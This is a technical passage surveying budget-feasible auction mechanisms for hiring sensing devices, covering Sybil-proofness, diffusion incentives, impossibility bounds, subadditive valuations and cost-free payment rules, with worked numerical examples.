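where Gᵢ is the set of items that owner i holds and c(S) is the total cost of S. For each affordable set, this formula removes the owner whose loss would hurt most and counts what remains. Suppose the platform can afford either a set in which three owners contribute 10, 6 and 4, or one in which they contribute 7, 6 and 5. If the values add up, the first set is worth 20 but only 10 without its largest contributor. The second is worth 18 and keeps 11, so the benchmark is 11.

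If no owner contributes more than 1 percent of the optimum, the new benchmark is at least 99 percent of the old one. With a monopolist, the new benchmark can be close to zero, and a mechanism can then meet a guarantee based on it while obtaining almost no value.

The basic mechanism sets a target value T from the bids of a random test group, as Bei and colleagues' mechanism does. An owner's items must all be inside the test group or all outside it, because an owner with items in both places could influence its own target. From the owners outside the group, the platform buys the set S that maximizes

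V(S) − (T/B) · c(S),

considering only sets worth at most T. It then makes VCG payments, which remove the incentive to lie about any bundle.

The cap on value keeps VCG payments within the budget, which they exceeded in earlier examples. Each owner receives at most B/T per unit of value that the platform would lose by removing that owner's items from S. With a budget of $60 and a target of 20, this is at most $3 per unit of lost value. For additive, submodular and XOS valuations, these losses add up to at most V(S), and V(S) is at most T, so the payments total at most B. The platform cannot buy a larger set and then discard the excess, because an owner who expected the platform to discard their items could lie to sell a different bundle.

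Neogi and colleagues combine this mechanism with another that handles very valuable items. The combination achieves a constant fraction of the new benchmark when valuations are XOS and costs never fall as a bundle grows, and payments always stay within the budget. The general version needs answers to difficult optimization problems, but a polynomial-time version exists when both values and costs are additive.

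### One owner with several names

In a Sybil attack, or false-name attack, one participant uses several identities. In the earlier example, five monitors cost $8, $12, $18, $19 and $25, and the budget is $60. Under the proportional-share rule, the cheapest monitor receives $19. Its owner could open more accounts and submit a copy of the same reading and an $8 bid from each.

| Accounts the owner uses | Accounts hired in total | Price for each | Owner receives | Genuine readings |
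|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $19 | $19 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | $18 | $36 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | $15 | $45 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | $12 | $48 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | $12 | $60 | 1 |

With five accounts, the owner takes the whole budget for a single reading. A coverage valuation would prevent the simple form of this attack, because a second sensor in the same place adds no value, but the owner could get around it by giving each account a false location.

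*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) treats the cost of creating an identity as a variable. Mechanism design usually assumes implicitly that this cost is infinite, while most research on false names sets it to zero. In the table, the extra accounts bring in at most $17 each on average, so a cost above $17 per account would deter all four attacks. A platform might impose such a cost by accepting only monitors with a manufacturer's certificate. But if the platform buys readings every month, an owner can recover the cost over many auctions.

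Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Budget-feasible Sybil-proof mechanisms for crowdsensing*, designed a mechanism for phone users who hide both their costs and their identities. They proved that it is truthful, individually rational and budget-feasible, and that users cannot gain from fake identities. They tested its efficiency in simulations.

Protection against false names usually reduces what an auction can achieve. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) identifies low social welfare (the total benefit to all participants) as the main disadvantage of auctions with this protection. With a fixed budget, the loss can be severe if copies are free and the platform cannot detect them.

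Suppose the platform treats identical bids alike, and five monitors each cost $6. An honest owner receives at most $12 on average, a fifth of the $60 budget. If one owner opens five more accounts, the platform receives ten identical bids, six of them from that owner. If the platform pays a total of T for the ten bids, that owner expects to receive 0.6T and has a cost of at most $6. To make the attack unprofitable, the platform must keep 0.6T − 6 at or below $12, so T can't exceed $30.

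Ten honest owners would submit the same bids. The platform could then hire only five of them on average, even though $60 would cover the costs of all ten. With 100 monitors that cost 60 cents each, the same reasoning (one of 50 owners opens 50 more accounts) shows that the platform can afford fewer than six. A platform in this position therefore cannot have both a constant ratio and full protection against false names. It would do better to make copies detectable or accounts expensive.

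### Rewards for inviting others

A device owner may also know of other devices that the platform has not reached. Under the proportional-share rule, the owner has a reason not to tell anyone about them. If the platform has reached only the $8 monitor, that monitor receives the whole $60, but it would receive $19 if the other four joined.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms Over Graphs*, studied diffusion mechanisms, which make it worthwhile for owners both to bid honestly and to pass on the invitation. Suppose seven monitors each cost $10 and form a chain in which each owner can invite only the next. With a budget of $60, the platform could afford six. If the first owner invites no one, the platform must pay up to $60 for the only available reading, and the owner makes $50. Inviting the next owner has to be at least as profitable. If the platform hires the first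 monitor, it must therefore pay the owner the whole $60. Otherwise it must pay the owner $50 for the invitation, which leaves enough for one other monitor. Either way the platform gets one reading instead of six, and in general no such mechanism has a ratio better than n.

The loss is smaller in a large market, where no single owner can plausibly claim to need the whole budget. When all devices are equally valuable, the mechanism queues owners by how many invitations separate them from the platform. It divides the budget equally into phases, and in each phase it tries to buy twice as many devices as in the previous one, at half the price per device. With a budget of $60 and at most 16 devices, there are four phases of $15 each.

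| Phase | Devices needed | Price for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $15.00 |
| 2 | 2 | $7.50 |
| 3 | 4 | $3.75 |
| 4 | 8 | $1.88 |

The platform goes down the queue and counts the devices that would accept the current price. When it has enough devices, it hires them and starts the next phase with the next device in the queue. If it reaches the end of the queue first, it hires nobody in that phase. The people an owner invites always come later in the queue, so they cannot displace the owner or lower the owner's price, but they may help complete the owner's group. The value obtained is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. A later paper, *Budget-Feasible Diffusion Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsourcing in Social Networks* (2025), develops the approach further and tests it on real datasets.

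An owner in the third phase could exploit this design by inviting three accounts of its own under false names, completing the group and collecting all $15.

*Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (Zheng, Ge and colleagues, 2024) addresses invitations and false identities together. In its example, a sponsor has a budget of 100 and eight participants do equal amounts of work. The three whom the sponsor contacts directly start with 20 each, the three they invite start with 5 each, and the last two start with 2.5 each. Everyone outside the first group then passes a fifth of their starting amount to whoever invited them. A participant in the first group who alone invited two others ends up with 22. The rewards total 80, leaving 20 for further recruits.

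Zheng and colleagues assume that an owner's accounts together cannot contribute more than the owner's real capacity, so the sponsor must be able to recognize copied work. They also leave out private costs. A participant at the end of a long chain may be paid less than the work costs, so the scheme cannot simply replace an auction.

### Paying for work the platform cannot observe

A device knows its hidden cost before the auction, but it chooses its hidden effort after the platform hires it. Threshold payments give the device a reason to report its cost honestly, but not to do the work properly.

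They can even make matters worse. Suppose the owner of the $25 monitor plans to invent its readings, which costs nothing. The owner's truthful bid is then $0, and the five bids are $0, $8, $12, $18 and $19. The platform hires the three lowest bidders for $18 each and gets two genuine readings. The device that delivers nothing useful ranks first, even though every owner has truthfully reported the cost of what they intend to deliver.

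Payment on delivery helps only if the platform can distinguish good work from bad. Suppose it checks a share q of the readings, detects every invented one it checks, and refuses to pay for it. A device with cost c and payment p earns p − c by working and an average of (1 − q)p by cheating, so working is at least as profitable only if q is at least c/p. For a given payment, devices with smaller profits therefore need more checking. In the original auction, where each winner receives $19, the platform would have to check 42 percent of readings to deter the monitor with a cost of $8 from cheating, and 95 percent to deter the one with a cost of $18.

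A deposit allows less frequent checks. If a cheating device loses a deposit F as well as its payment, the condition becomes q(p + F) ≥ c. With checks on one reading in five, the $18 monitor would need a deposit of $71, which is a lot to ask of an owner who expects to make $1. If a tenth of the checks wrongly reject honest work, the deposit has to rise to $81, and the $18 monitor loses $1 on average even when it is honest. Its owner would have to raise the bid to cover the risk of a wrongful penalty.

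The platform can check a computing task by repeating a sample of the work and comparing the results, but to check an air reading it needs a reference instrument or other sensors nearby, and the cost of checking leaves less money for data. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Mobile Crowdsourcing Without Verification* (2023) surveys methods from game theory and online learning for platforms that know less than their workers do.

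Withholding payment protects the budget but doesn't provide the missing reading. The survey by Liu, Chan and colleagues describes mechanisms by Chandra and colleagues that reassign tasks when workers fail to finish them, so that all the tasks are finished by a deadline. A sensing platform could use the withheld money to hire a replacement if it discovers the failure in time to take the measurement.

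## What no truthful mechanism can guarantee within a budget

When all devices are equally useful, the proportional-share rule guarantees half of the full-information optimum. No deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more, even with unlimited computing time. Singer's proof works with just two devices.

Suppose a platform has a budget of $60 and two equally useful devices cost $31 each. The platform can afford only one, and it must hire one because a mechanism that hires nobody here has no finite approximation ratio. If the hired device's cost falls to $20, monotonicity keeps it hired. Its threshold depends only on the other bid, so the platform must still pay it at least $31. That leaves at most $29, which is too little for the other device. The platform gets the value of one device, although it could hire both for $51 if it knew their costs. The extra $11 removes the cheaper device's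 incentive to claim a cost of $31.

Equal values are a special case of additive and submodular valuations, so the bound applies to those classes too.

### Stronger bounds

Chen and colleagues raised the deterministic bound to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, using one large device worth √2 and two small ones worth 1 each. If the platform could afford all three but hires only the large one, it falls short by a factor of (2 + √2)/√2 = 1 + √2. If it could afford the large device and one small one but hires only a small one, the factor is the same. A mechanism with a better ratio must avoid both mistakes.

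Suppose such a mechanism exists and the budget is $60. Let one small device bid $42 and the other bid b, somewhere between $12 and $18. The large device's threshold cannot be $60 − b or more throughout any part of this range. If it were, the large device could bid zero, which would make all three affordable, so the mechanism would have to hire at least two. Paying the large device its threshold would leave at most b, which is too little for the $42 device, so the mechanism would have to hire the other small device for exactly its bid. That device could then gain by bidding slightly more.

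The proof uses this fact twice, swapping the small devices' roles the second time. The exact numbers depend on the mechanism. For example, the large device's threshold might be $44 when the small devices bid $14 and $42, and also when they bid $42 and $15. If the large device bid $44.50, it would then lose in both cases.

| Large device | Small device 1 | Small device 2 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
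| $44.50 | $14 | $42 | The platform must hire both small devices, so device 2 has a threshold of at least $42 |
| $44.50 | $42 | $15 | The platform must hire both small devices, so device 1 has a threshold of at least $42 |
| $44.50 | $14 | $15 | Both small devices win, and the platform owes them at least $84 |

In the first two rows, the platform could afford the large device and the cheaper small one, so hiring a single small device would be the mistake described above. The last row exceeds the budget, so no such mechanism exists.

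Chen and colleagues proved a bound of 2 for randomized mechanisms. A simplified version of their proof uses two devices, each worth 1, whose costs add up to exactly $60. In whole dollars there are 59 such pairs of costs, from $1 and $59 to $59 and $1. A deterministic truthful mechanism can hire both devices for at most one of these pairs. If it hired both at $20 and $40 and also at $30 and $30, the second device's threshold would be at least $40 when the first bids $20, and the first device's threshold would be at least $30 when the second bids $30. With bids of $20 and $30, both would win, and the platform would owe at least $70, which exceeds the $60 budget.

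A universally truthful mechanism chooses at random among deterministic truthful ones. If one of the 59 pairs is also chosen at random, the mechanism therefore hires both devices with probability at most 1/59. So for at least one pair, the mechanism's average value is at most 60/59, while the optimum is 2. Steps smaller than a dollar bring the ratio of the optimum to the average value as close to 2 as desired.

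### The remaining gaps

The randomized mechanism of Gravin and colleagues matches the bound of 2 for additive valuations. The other best known ratios, including those cited in *Compensation Design*, are still some way from their bounds.

| Valuation | Random choices | Best known ratio | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | no | 3 | 2.41 |
| Additive | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Monotone submodular | no | 3.798 | 2.41 |
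| Monotone submodular | yes | 3.798 | 2 |
| Non-monotone submodular | no | 18.9 | 2.41 |
| Non-monotone submodular | yes | 9.742 | 2 |

The limits for submodular valuations all come from additive examples, so they don't reflect overlap. These examples also rely on devices that cost a large share of the budget, and in large additive markets the limit falls to about 1.58.

Gravin and colleagues showed why the deterministic gap for additive valuations is hard to close. Their analysis compares the mechanism with the fractional optimum, and no deterministic mechanism can achieve a ratio below 3 against that benchmark. Suppose three equally useful devices cost $31 each, the budget is $60, and the platform hires one device. If that device's cost falls to zero, the platform still owes it at least $31 and cannot hire another. The fractional optimum is then about 2.94 (the free device plus 60/31 of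 the others), but the true optimum is only 2. Proving a ratio below 3 therefore requires comparing the mechanism with the true optimum, which is much harder to compute.

Weakening the definition of truthfulness can improve the ratio. *Breaking Barriers, Finding Boundaries*, by de Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues, examines which part of the requirement causes the loss. If the definition requires only that a lie not improve a device's worst possible outcome, the best ratio a deterministic mechanism can achieve is the golden ratio, about 1.62. If it requires only that a lie not improve the device's best possible outcome, the limit is again 2.

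### Tasks that need every member of a group

These limits are all constants, but no constant guarantee is possible when devices complement each other. Suppose a remote sensor can deliver its readings through a chain of three relays, which are worthless unless the platform hires all three. Each relay costs $1, the budget is $60, and any other route would cost more than $60.

A mechanism with a finite ratio must hire the three relays whenever their bids total $60 or less, because nothing else has any value. If all three bid $1, any one of them could raise its bid to $58 and still be hired, so the platform must pay each relay at least $58, or $174 in total. Singer's general proof uses the same argument. If a task needs a complete group of k devices and each bids a small amount ε, any one member could raise its bid to B − (k − 1)ε and still be hired, so all k thresholds are close to the whole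 budget. The theorem covers any task that no single device can complete, including finding a path through a network or connecting all its points.

Singer's theorem covers deterministic mechanisms, but randomization does not help either. If a route needs two relays whose costs add up to exactly $60, the argument about the 59 pairs applies directly. For at least one pair, a universally truthful mechanism hires both relays with probability at most 1/59, and finer cost steps make this bound as small as desired.

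A single indispensable device can cause a similar loss. Suppose a gateway with a built-in sensor is worth 1, and forty other sensors are worth 1 each, but only if the gateway forwards their readings. A deterministic mechanism with a finite ratio for every set of costs must hire the gateway at any bid up to the $60 budget. Truthfulness then requires paying the gateway the entire budget, which leaves nothing for the other sensors, even if they cost only a few cents. Singer compares such a device to a corkscrew among bottles of wine.

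A platform can avoid the gateway problem by owning the gateway. For relays, it can look for a second route. Suppose two separate routes have three relays each, and the platform hires the cheaper route only if the bids on the more expensive one total $20 or less. Each winning relay is paid its threshold, the bid at which its route would cost as much as the other. No threshold can exceed $20, so the total payment never exceeds $60. If the routes cost $3 and $15, and each relay on the cheaper route bids $1, each winner receives $13, for a total of $39. If the more expensive route costs over $20, the platform hires nobody, so the rule has no worst-case guarantee.

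With only one route, the platform can offer each relay $20. This works if no relay costs more than $20, but it fails if one costs $21, even if the others cost almost nothing. Changing the task so that devices can replace one another is a more thorough remedy. Sensors with their own mobile connections do not depend on a chain of relays, and if their values overlap only through coverage, the mechanisms for submodular valuations apply.

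### Valuations between these extremes

A valuation is subadditive if V(S ∪ T) ≤ V(S) + V(T) for all sets S and T, so two groups are never worth more together than separately. The relays violate this condition because they have value only together. Every submodular valuation is subadditive, but so are some valuations in which a device becomes more useful as the platform hires others.

The value of radio beacons that help locate a vehicle can be subadditive without being submodular. Suppose one or two beacons show roughly where the vehicle is, which is worth 1, and three fix its exact position, which is worth 2. The valuation is not submodular because the second beacon adds nothing but the third adds 1. It is subadditive because the third beacon adds no more than it would be worth alone.

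An XOS valuation is the highest of several additive valuations. The class of XOS valuations lies between the submodular and subadditive classes. Suppose a platform can run a computation on type A devices or type B devices, but not both. It can hire two A devices, worth 3 each, and one B device, worth 4. If it has already hired the B device, the first A device adds nothing, because 3 is less than 4. The second adds 2, because the two A devices are together worth 6.

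In an XOS valuation, the platform can divide the value of any set among its members so that no smaller group is worth less than the sum of its shares. For the two A devices, the shares are 3 each. The three beacons are worth 2 together, and this value cannot be divided in the same way. Each pair is worth 1, so its shares can total at most 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every beacon twice, so the shares of all three can total at most 1.5, which is less than 2.

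Bei and colleagues used these shares to design a mechanism for XOS valuations with a constant ratio:

1. The platform calculates the best value that its budget could buy from a random test group.
2. It divides this value by eight times the budget to get a rate t, which converts dollars into value.
3. Among the remaining devices, it finds the set S* that maximizes V(S) − t·c(S), where c(S) is the total cost of S.
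4. It divides the value of S* into shares and runs a mechanism for additive valuations on S*, using the shares as the devices' values.

The last step is safe because whatever devices the additive mechanism hires are worth at least the sum of their shares.

### What the platform can compute

A platform with 50 devices cannot list the value of every set of devices, because there are more than a quadrillion sets. Theorists therefore measure computing time by the number of queries an algorithm makes to the valuation. A value query returns the value of a given set. A demand query takes a price for each device and returns the set with the highest value after subtracting the prices of its devices.

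For submodular valuations, value queries are enough to achieve a constant ratio. Singer proved that for XOS valuations, no algorithm can achieve a ratio substantially better than √n without exponentially many value queries. This holds even if the platform knows every cost, so the obstacle is finding a good set rather than the devices' incentives.

For example, a buyer with a $100 budget might face 10,000 devices that cost $1 each. There may be a hidden team of 100 devices worth 100 together, while other affordable sets are worth very little. A set of 1,000 devices chosen without knowledge of the team would include about ten of its members, which would contribute about 10 in value. But the valuation also gives every device a value slightly above 0.01, so the set is already worth slightly more than 10. A value query therefore returns the same answer whether or not the team exists. In Singer's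 proof, very small sets also have a value equal to their size, which hides chance variations in the number of team members.

One demand query at a price of 0.5 per device would reveal the team, because the team is worth 100 and costs 50, a far larger surplus than any other set offers. But answering a demand query can be a hard optimization problem, so a guarantee that relies on such queries is practical only if the platform can answer them quickly.

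The first constant approximation ratio for XOS valuations was 768. *On Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design for Symmetric Submodular Objectives* (2017) improved it by adjusting the parameters of the same mechanism. That mechanism also needs to find the shares, which demand queries do not directly provide. *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (Neogi et al., 2024) achieved a constant ratio in polynomial time using only demand queries, and significantly reduced the constant. These constant ratios are possible because all the devices are present from the start. No online mechanism has a constant ratio for XOS valuations.

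### Random offers for subadditive valuations

Without shares, the platform needs another way to divide its budget. Suppose it has found a valuable set S* and makes each member a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with offers totalling $60. In the worst case, an adversary sees the offers and then distributes up to $60 of costs among the devices. If three devices are each offered $20 and their costs are $21, $21 and $0, the first two refuse and the platform gets only the third.

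Random offers prevent this. Suppose the platform draws its offers from the same distribution that the adversary uses to draw costs. For every device in S*, either the offer is at least the cost or the cost is at least the offer, so under subadditivity the values of these two groups add up to at least V(S*). By symmetry, the platform gets at least half of V(S*) on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single distribution of offers achieves this against every possible set of costs.

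This argument, implicit in Bei and colleagues' work, proves that a constant ratio exists. Neogi et al. turned it into an explicit mechanism, but finding the distribution takes exponential time. Until 2025, the best ratio achieved in polynomial time was of order log n/log log n. *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) reduced it to order log log n using demand queries.

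Their method concentrates the budget on a random subset of S*. The platform draws this subset so that each device appears in it with a probability of at most κ and the subset's value is as high as possible on average. If κ is 1/10, the platform can spend its whole $60 on a subset that accounts, on average, for at most a tenth of the total cost of S*. The calculation that produces the subsets also produces prices, and the platform divides its budget in proportion to those prices.

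Let L(κ) be the highest average value of a random subset of S* that includes each device with a probability of at most κ. Neogi and colleagues show that the devices accepting the offers are worth at least L(κ) − L(κ²) on average, apart from a small loss when the subset accounts for an unusually large share of the cost. L(κ²) is an upper bound on the average value of the devices that refuse. It involves κ² because drawing a subset of a subset multiplies the two probabilities.

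The platform therefore needs a κ that causes a large drop in value when squared. With 65,536 devices, five squarings take κ from 1/2 to about one in four billion and L from at least half of V(S*) to almost zero, so at least one squaring must reduce L by about a tenth of V(S*). The ratio comes from the number of squarings, which grows as log log n.

The guarantee for these offers holds only if the total cost of S* is below the budget by a factor of order log log n. If the cost is higher, the valuation is close enough to an XOS valuation for the platform to calculate suitable offers another way.

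No single κ can give a constant approximation ratio for every subadditive valuation. Probabilities that vary between devices might, but it is not known whether a polynomial-time mechanism can achieve a constant ratio. Gravin and colleagues conjecture that with unlimited computing time the best possible ratio for subadditive valuations is 2, the same as for additive ones.

### Why equal shares are hard to avoid

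Approximation ratios describe the worst case, but for equally useful devices, Singer also proved a theorem that applies to every set of bids. It covers deterministic mechanisms that are anonymous (they ignore devices' identities) and weakly stable (a winner that lowers its bid never displaces another). If such a mechanism is truthful and budget-feasible and hires k devices, no winner's bid can exceed B/k. The argument for three monitors sharing $60 works for any k. Among truthful, budget-feasible mechanisms in this class, the proportional-share rule hires the most devices.

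No deterministic mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2, so the proportional-share rule's worst-case guarantee is the best possible even outside this class. The theorem still allows other mechanisms. For example, a platform could always hire only the cheapest device and satisfy both conditions.

Anonymity is a natural requirement when devices are equally useful, but giving it up can help a platform that knows something about their costs. For example, a platform with a $60 budget might offer $40 to a device it expects to be expensive and $20 to another. If their costs are $35 and $15, both accept, whereas the proportional-share rule would hire only the cheaper one because $35 is more than half the budget. But if their costs are $45 and $25, both refuse and the platform gets nothing.

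## Counting what is spent, and paying without cost reports

The approximation ratios so far compare only the value of the hired devices. By that measure, a platform that spends its whole $60 budget does as well as one that buys the same readings for $20. This makes sense for a city department that loses whatever it doesn't spend by the end of the year, but a company could use the money elsewhere. If a platform can state the value of its readings in dollars, it can aim instead for welfare (the value of the hired devices minus their costs) or for its own gain (their value minus the payments). The two differ by the devices' total profit.

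Suppose the budget is $60. A mobile laboratory is worth $61 and costs $60 to run, while a rooftop station is worth $50 and costs $5, so the platform can afford only one of them. The laboratory has the higher value, but hiring it produces welfare of $1, compared with $45 for the station.

### Welfare without knowledge of costs

For additive valuations, *From Welfare to Utility* gives a deterministic truthful mechanism with an approximation ratio of 2 + √2, or about 3.41, for welfare. It adapts Chen and colleagues' mechanism, which achieves the same ratio for value. The platform first discards every device that bids more than its value or more than the budget. It then chooses between a single device and the winners of the proportional-share rule as before, but using welfare in place of value.

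The proportional-share rule ranks devices by value per dollar of cost, v/c. This also ranks them by welfare per dollar, since (v − c)/c = v/c − 1. Let V and C be the total value and cost of the winners and the first rejected device together, and suppose C is within the budget B. Then B could buy at most V − C of welfare from the rejected devices. If it could buy more, the first of them would provide more than (V − C)/B of welfare per dollar, and so more than 1 + (V − C)/B of value per dollar. Since C is at most B, this is at least V/B, so the device would have been hired under the rule.

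No deterministic mechanism can achieve a ratio better than 2.41 for welfare. The same limit holds for value, and it extends to welfare because the two are nearly equal when every reading is worth far more than it costs.

In the example, the platform hires the station because that produces the most welfare. The station would still win with any bid below $49, the bid at which hiring it would produce $1 of welfare, the same as hiring the laboratory. Its threshold payment is therefore $49. Of the $45 in welfare, the station's owner gets $44 and the platform gets $1.

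### The platform's own gain

Without some knowledge of costs, no truthful mechanism can guarantee the platform any fixed fraction of the best possible gain, even with one device. Suppose a monitor's value and the budget are both $60, and the monitor's cost can be anything up to $60. If the platform knew the cost, it would pay exactly that and keep the rest. Otherwise, it has to offer a price, possibly random, that doesn't depend on the monitor's bid.

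No distribution of price offers can guarantee the platform at least a tenth of the optimum at every cost. If the cost is $59, only an offer of at least $59 but less than $60 brings any gain, and that gain is at most $1, which is the whole optimum. The platform must therefore make such an offer at least a tenth of the time. If the cost is $59.90, it must make an offer between $59.90 and $60 at least a tenth of the time, and the same holds for costs ever closer to $60. But as the range shrinks to nothing, the probability of an offer within it also falls to zero, so it eventually drops below a tenth. The same argument rules out any other positive fraction, provided that costs can come arbitrarily close to the $60 value. If costs were in whole cents, a suitable lottery over prices would secure about 11 percent of the optimum.

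A platform that knows the probability distribution of each device's cost can do much better. If the monitor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $60, the monitor accepts an offer of p with probability p/60, and the platform gains p(60 − p)/60 on average. The best offer is $30, which gives the platform an average gain of $15, half of what it would gain if it knew the monitor's exact cost.

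The general method uses the virtual cost

φ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that the cost is at most c and f is the density of the distribution. The second term reflects the fact that a higher price also goes to a device that would have accepted less. The platform raises its offer until φ equals the device's value. In the example φ(c) is 2c, which reaches $60 at a price of $30.

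If the budget applies only on average and φ never falls as the cost rises, the best truthful mechanism is to make each device a separate offer of this kind. The platform lowers the offers if average spending would exceed the budget, and otherwise keeps the surplus.

When the budget is a hard limit, more devices might accept offers than the platform can pay. To prevent this, *From Welfare to Utility* divides the devices into those priced above about 42 percent of the budget and those priced lower. The platform makes offers to only one group, depending on how much of the expected gain each group accounts for. It approaches expensive devices in order of gain and cheap ones in order of gain per dollar, skipping any whose price exceeds the remaining money. This guarantees at least 20 percent of the average gain from the best truthful mechanism with the same information. If no price exceeds 4 percent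 of the budget, making offers to all the devices in order of gain per dollar guarantees about 88 percent.

### Welfare when contributions overlap

With submodular valuations, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal welfare, even if it knows every cost. Suppose the best set is worth $100 and costs $70, for a welfare of $30. An algorithm that finds 63 percent of the value for the same cost loses $7. *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (Deng, Karbasi and colleagues, 2025) designs truthful auctions for welfare without a budget and uses a weaker benchmark because of this limit.

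Cui and colleagues added the budget. They require the hired set S to satisfy

V(S) − c(S) ≥ γ·V(O) − c(O),

where O is the set with the highest welfare within the budget and c(S) is the total cost of S. The factor γ reduces the value of O but not its cost. Their mechanism achieves γ = 0.0877 for monotone submodular valuations and 0.0328 for non-monotone ones, apart from an additive error that the platform can make as small as it likes.

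If the best set O is worth $1,000 and costs $50, its welfare is $950, and the guarantee for monotone valuations is $87.70 − $50 = $37.70. If O costs $90, the guaranteed amount is negative and therefore useless to the platform. The guarantee is useful only when O is worth more than about 11 times its cost, or about 30 times for non-monotone valuations.

The mechanism is the clock auction that Cui and colleagues adapted to make BFM-VM. It offers a device

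m/(β + ρ/B),

where m is its marginal contribution and ρ is a target for the platform's gain that rises each round. BFM-VM sets β to 0. For welfare with monotone valuations, β is 3, so no device receives more than a third of the value it adds. The platform cannot observe welfare because costs are private, but this limit ensures that at least two thirds of a set's value is welfare.

In simulations on three social networks, the mechanism produced 1.2 to 26 times as much welfare as the best of three auctions built with the method of Deng and colleagues. Those auctions were at a disadvantage because Cui and colleagues adapted them to a budget only by cutting off the list of winners when the money ran out.

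### Letting devices set their own prices

Truthful mechanisms pay winners more than their costs and restrict the platform to monotone selection rules. A platform could instead pay devices their asking prices and rely on competition to keep those prices down. Evaluating this approach means examining its equilibrium, in which no device can gain by changing its own price while the others keep theirs.

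Bhawalkar, Dean and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibria and Learning in Modular Marketplaces*, studied this arrangement for sellers of software modules and found that choosing the best affordable set can lead to an equilibrium in which the platform gets far less value than it could. Suppose the budget is $60 and ten monitors cost nothing to run. One is worth 1.1, the others are worth 1 each, and all ask for $60. The platform hires only the monitor worth 1.1, although at lower prices it could have hired all ten, worth 10.1 in total. Another monitor that cut its price to $1 would still lose, because the platform could not afford both and would prefer the more valuable one.

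The platform can avoid this by hiring in order of price per unit of value and stopping at the first device that doesn't fit the budget. Any losing monitor could then get hired by asking for less. In one equilibrium of the earlier example, with costs of $8, $12, $18, $19 and $25, the three cheapest monitors each ask for just under $19 and the others ask for their costs. The platform hires the same three monitors as under the proportional-share rule and pays almost the same amount.

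For additive valuations, Bhawalkar and colleagues proved that every equilibrium under this selection rule obtains at least

(1 − λ)²/(2 − λ)

of the full-information optimum, where λ is the largest cost divided by the budget. This is about 46 percent if no device costs more than a twentieth of the budget, and it approaches half as λ falls. The result also covers near-equilibria, in which devices could still gain amounts that are tiny compared with the smallest cost. Some tolerance is necessary because an exact equilibrium may not exist. A similar bound applies if the platform will hire, for example, only one monitor per street.

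Owners could calculate equilibrium prices only if they knew one another's costs, which Bhawalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic. They proved that devices can find such prices by trial and error if the platform repeats the same purchase many times and every device uses a standard type of learning algorithm. The platform helps by paying tiny bonuses that steer the prices and by telling each device the highest price at which it would have won. That price is the device's threshold, so the platform still has to do the calculation that truthful payments require.

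### Payment without bids

*Compensation Design* removes prices as well. The platform announces a payment formula, and each device decides only whether to take part. If the participants form the set S, device i receives

pᵢ = B · (V(S) − V(S without i))/V(S).

Sensors P, Q and R from the earlier coverage example together cover 12 cells, and each covers 3 cells that the others don't. With a budget of $60, each is paid 60 · 3/12 = $15. Their costs are $10, $12 and $6, so all three take part. The platform keeps the remaining $15 because no one is paid for the three cells that both P and Q cover. If we calculate for each device the value lost if it alone left, these losses add up to at most V(S) when the valuation is submodular, so payments stay within the budget.

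If every cost is below the budget and the valuation is monotone submodular, a stable outcome always exists. A device outside S gains by joining exactly when

(1 − cᵢ/B) · V(S with i) > V(S).

Equivalently, its arrival raises the product of V(S) and the factors (1 − cⱼ/B) for all participants j. A device with a reason to leave also raises this product by leaving, so every self-interested move increases the product as long as the value is positive. There are only finitely many sets, so the moves must eventually stop.

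The value of a stable outcome follows from the decisions of the devices that stay out. By the inequality above, such a device would add at most V(S) · cᵢ/(B − cᵢ), which is no more than V(S) · (cᵢ/B)/(1 − λ). The devices in the optimum cost at most B in total, so those missing from S would add at most V(S)/(1 − λ). The ratio is therefore at most

1 + 1/(1 − λ) = (2 − λ)/(1 − λ),

or about 2.05 when no device costs more than a twentieth of the budget.

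### Why ignoring costs limits the ratio to 2

No deterministic formula that ignores costs can guarantee a ratio below 2. If the budget is $60 and thirteen equally useful devices cost $10 each, a stable outcome contains at most six devices, since each must receive at least $10. For any six devices that stayed out, each would have received at most $10 for joining alone, since it would have joined for more.

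Suppose the participants' costs fall to zero, and each of the six outsiders' costs falls to exactly the payment it would have received for joining. The formula doesn't depend on costs, so the payments are the same and the outcome is still stable. But the six outsiders now cost at most $60 in total, so a platform that knew the costs could hire them along with all the participants. The optimum is therefore at least twice the value of the stable outcome. The same argument works with many more devices and smaller costs.

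The rule also gives no useful guarantee when a device may cost the whole budget, because that device gains nothing by joining. A randomized version achieves a ratio of 3 without any limit on costs, which is better than the 3.798 of the best truthful mechanism. With probability 1/3, the platform announces that it will pay the whole budget to the most valuable participant, and otherwise it uses the marginal-contribution formula. The guarantee assumes that a device with nothing to gain or lose makes the choice the platform prefers.

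### Shapley payments can go round in circles

Another option is to divide the whole budget among participants in proportion to their Shapley values. A participant's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. P and Q would each receive $22.50, and R would receive $15. But *Compensation Design* shows that these payments may have no stable outcome. In one of its examples, scaled to a budget of $60, four devices with overlapping contributions have costs of $15, $10, $12 and $20.

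| Taking part | Next move | Payment at stake | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 joins | $10.38 | $10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 leaves | $14.62 | $15 |
| 2, 3 | 4 joins | $20.50 | $20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 leaves | $9.50 | $10 |
| 3, 4 | 1 joins | $15.38 | $15 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 leaves | $19.62 | $20 |

The last move brings back the original pair. Every other possible group also has at least one device that would gain by joining or leaving. Similar examples exist however small the costs are relative to the budget.

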